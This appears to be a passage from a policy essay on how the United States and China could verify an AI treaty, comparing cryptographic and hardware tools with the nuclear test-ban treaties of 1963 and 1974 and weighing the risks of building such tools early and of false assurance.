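Asia Society warned before the talks began that rivalry would make any discussion of AI safety vulnerable to worries about access and verification. Some experts in both countries think cryptography can ease those worries. An article in Lawfare argues that cryptographic techniques would let the two states verify an AI treaty without giving up their secrets. Dong Ting, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without disclosing a model's weights or data.

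Both are right about small calculations but too hopeful about large ones, since nobody has produced such a proof for a large training run. Dong's outsider could also be a Chinese auditor, whom Beijing would admit much more readily than an American inspector. Even so, Dong wants someone else as well as the developer to hold the records, which would make them useful to a foreign verifier later.

Some information may need less protection than governments assume. In Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, researchers from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argue that the leading companies in both countries already understand the industry's general technical measures, so publishing them would be unlikely to change the balance between the countries. This seems reasonable for industry-wide trends, but a notice about one state's largest training run would give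 a rival more specific information.

Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. That leaves little room for an international inspectorate like the IAEA, though it doesn't exclude a bilateral deal. In a Carnegie Endowment commentary, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel" and calls it modest and pragmatic. If each country acts separately at home, it doesn't have to admit foreign inspectors, but it also gets no proof of what the other is doing.

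Chinese commentators worry more about who benefits. Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological lead, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The same article calls three-way nuclear negotiations unfair at this stage because China's arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. Whichever side thought it was behind in AI could object to a cap on training compute for the same reason.

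American officials have given Cui some grounds for this reading. Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay ahead. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

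The chip policy also affects verification, because Washington would find records signed by American chips easiest to believe, and Chinese data centres full of those chips are becoming less likely. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence, and Bessent says that Chinese buyers have ordered few of them while China develops its own. Trump said on 20 November that he would accept selling China no chips at all. If Chinese laboratories move to Chinese chips, Washington will face the root-key problem in reverse. That prospect makes taps and re-running more attractive than records signed by chips.

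### The precedent of 1963

According to Berkowitz, some observers compare the AI incident channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in June 1963. Like the channel, the hotline needed no verification. On 5 August, about six weeks after the hotline agreement, the two countries and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which did limit weapons.

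The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect most of these without entering the other's territory. A test in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris that aircraft can collect beyond the border, and from October 1963 American satellites watched for the flashes. The negotiators could not agree on the on-site inspections that a ban on underground tests would have needed, so they left those tests out, and the treaty has no inspections.

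The precedent suggests that the United States and China could begin with what each can already observe from outside and leave the rest for later, but the comparison fails in at least three ways.

Atmospheric nuclear tests are unmistakable, but satellite images of a data centre don't show whether its chips are training a model or answering users. Almost every rule about AI therefore resembles a ban on underground tests, which the negotiators of 1963 set aside because it was hard to verify.

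The partial ban also reduced the harm from testing, even though states kept testing. Both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before, but they did so underground, where far less fallout reached people. Moving a training run from a declared site to a hidden one does not reduce harm, because the model is just as capable.

One secret nuclear test would also have changed little in 1963, when both superpowers had already carried out hundreds. But a state could copy the model from a single forbidden training run as often as it liked, so an AI agreement can tolerate fewer undetected violations than a test ban can.

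A later treaty is closer to the example agreement. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons. Like a limit of 10^26 operations, this is a public ceiling on a quantity that only the prover knows exactly. The two countries spent years arguing over whether seismic estimates of Soviet tests showed violations. In 1988 each side let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site, and the treaty entered into force in 1990 with a stricter system of checks. The joint experiment helped settle the technical dispute, but it came 14 years after the treaty was signed, and AI development is unlikely to pause for that long.

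### Will the tools be ready in time?

The most hopeful estimate comes from Oxford, where Harack and colleagues (2025) examined several possible agreements in *Verification for International AI Governance*, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. They concluded that states could verify some of these agreements with existing hardware, while others would need large investments in new equipment. They wrote that checking rules on AI work in data centres appeared possible "within a few years" if governments made a serious effort.

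The condition is important because more than a year after their report appeared in July 2025, nobody had built a system like Cankaya's, let alone tried one against a hostile state. The developers' timetables run from the late 2020s into the early 2030s. If training compute continues to double every six months, the largest runs will be about 64 times bigger in three years. A tool designed for today's clusters would have to cope with that growth and with any new training methods developed in the meantime.

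Some people in both countries think governments are already late. Tsinghua CISS urged both to move quickly in a commentary published after official talks resumed. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that research on controlling AI is short of time rather than chips, energy or money, and that the two countries could create that time together. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in an essay that people could lose control of superintelligent systems. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for a pause that "can't wait until 2027", a date by which no verification system described here could be in service.

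This is the main argument for funding the research before anyone agrees on a treaty. On 28 July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* responds to the request, arguing that such tools would let both countries slow down without relying on naive trust. Amodo Design develops this kind of equipment, so it has a commercial interest in the funding, but the history of nuclear testing supports the argument for early research. The United States began funding large-scale research on detecting underground explosions in 1959, and seismologists became much better at distinguishing them from earthquakes. This let negotiators in later decades consider limits that had not been feasible in 1963.

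There is also a case against building the tools early, which funding proposals tend to overlook. Some of the tools would alarm the other side before any treaty existed, as the dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip suggests. Better methods for finding hidden data centres would also help states choose targets. And a state that expects its rival to be able to detect secret training in 2029 has a reason to finish that training before then.

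False assurance may be the more serious danger. During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and accounted for the declared material. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had been running a secret enrichment programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. The inspections had correctly checked what they were designed to check, but governments had taken too much comfort from the results.

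The same mistake would be easy to make with AI. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Beijing is secretly training a forbidden model, and that if it is, it is equally likely to be using a declared site or a hidden one. The checks catch 90 per cent of violations at declared sites and none at hidden ones. After a year without an alarm, the chance that Beijing is cheating has fallen only to about 12 per cent. If Washington took the clean record as proof of compliance, it might cut the intelligence work that was its only means of finding violations at hidden sites.

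These objections are stronger against some tools than others. Network taps, sealed rooms and exact re-running don't let anyone disable chips remotely, and researchers can develop them in the open on public models. Chips that a foreign government can disable are much harder to justify before a treaty exists. Early research would also show how much each method misses, which officials need to know to make even the rough calculation above.
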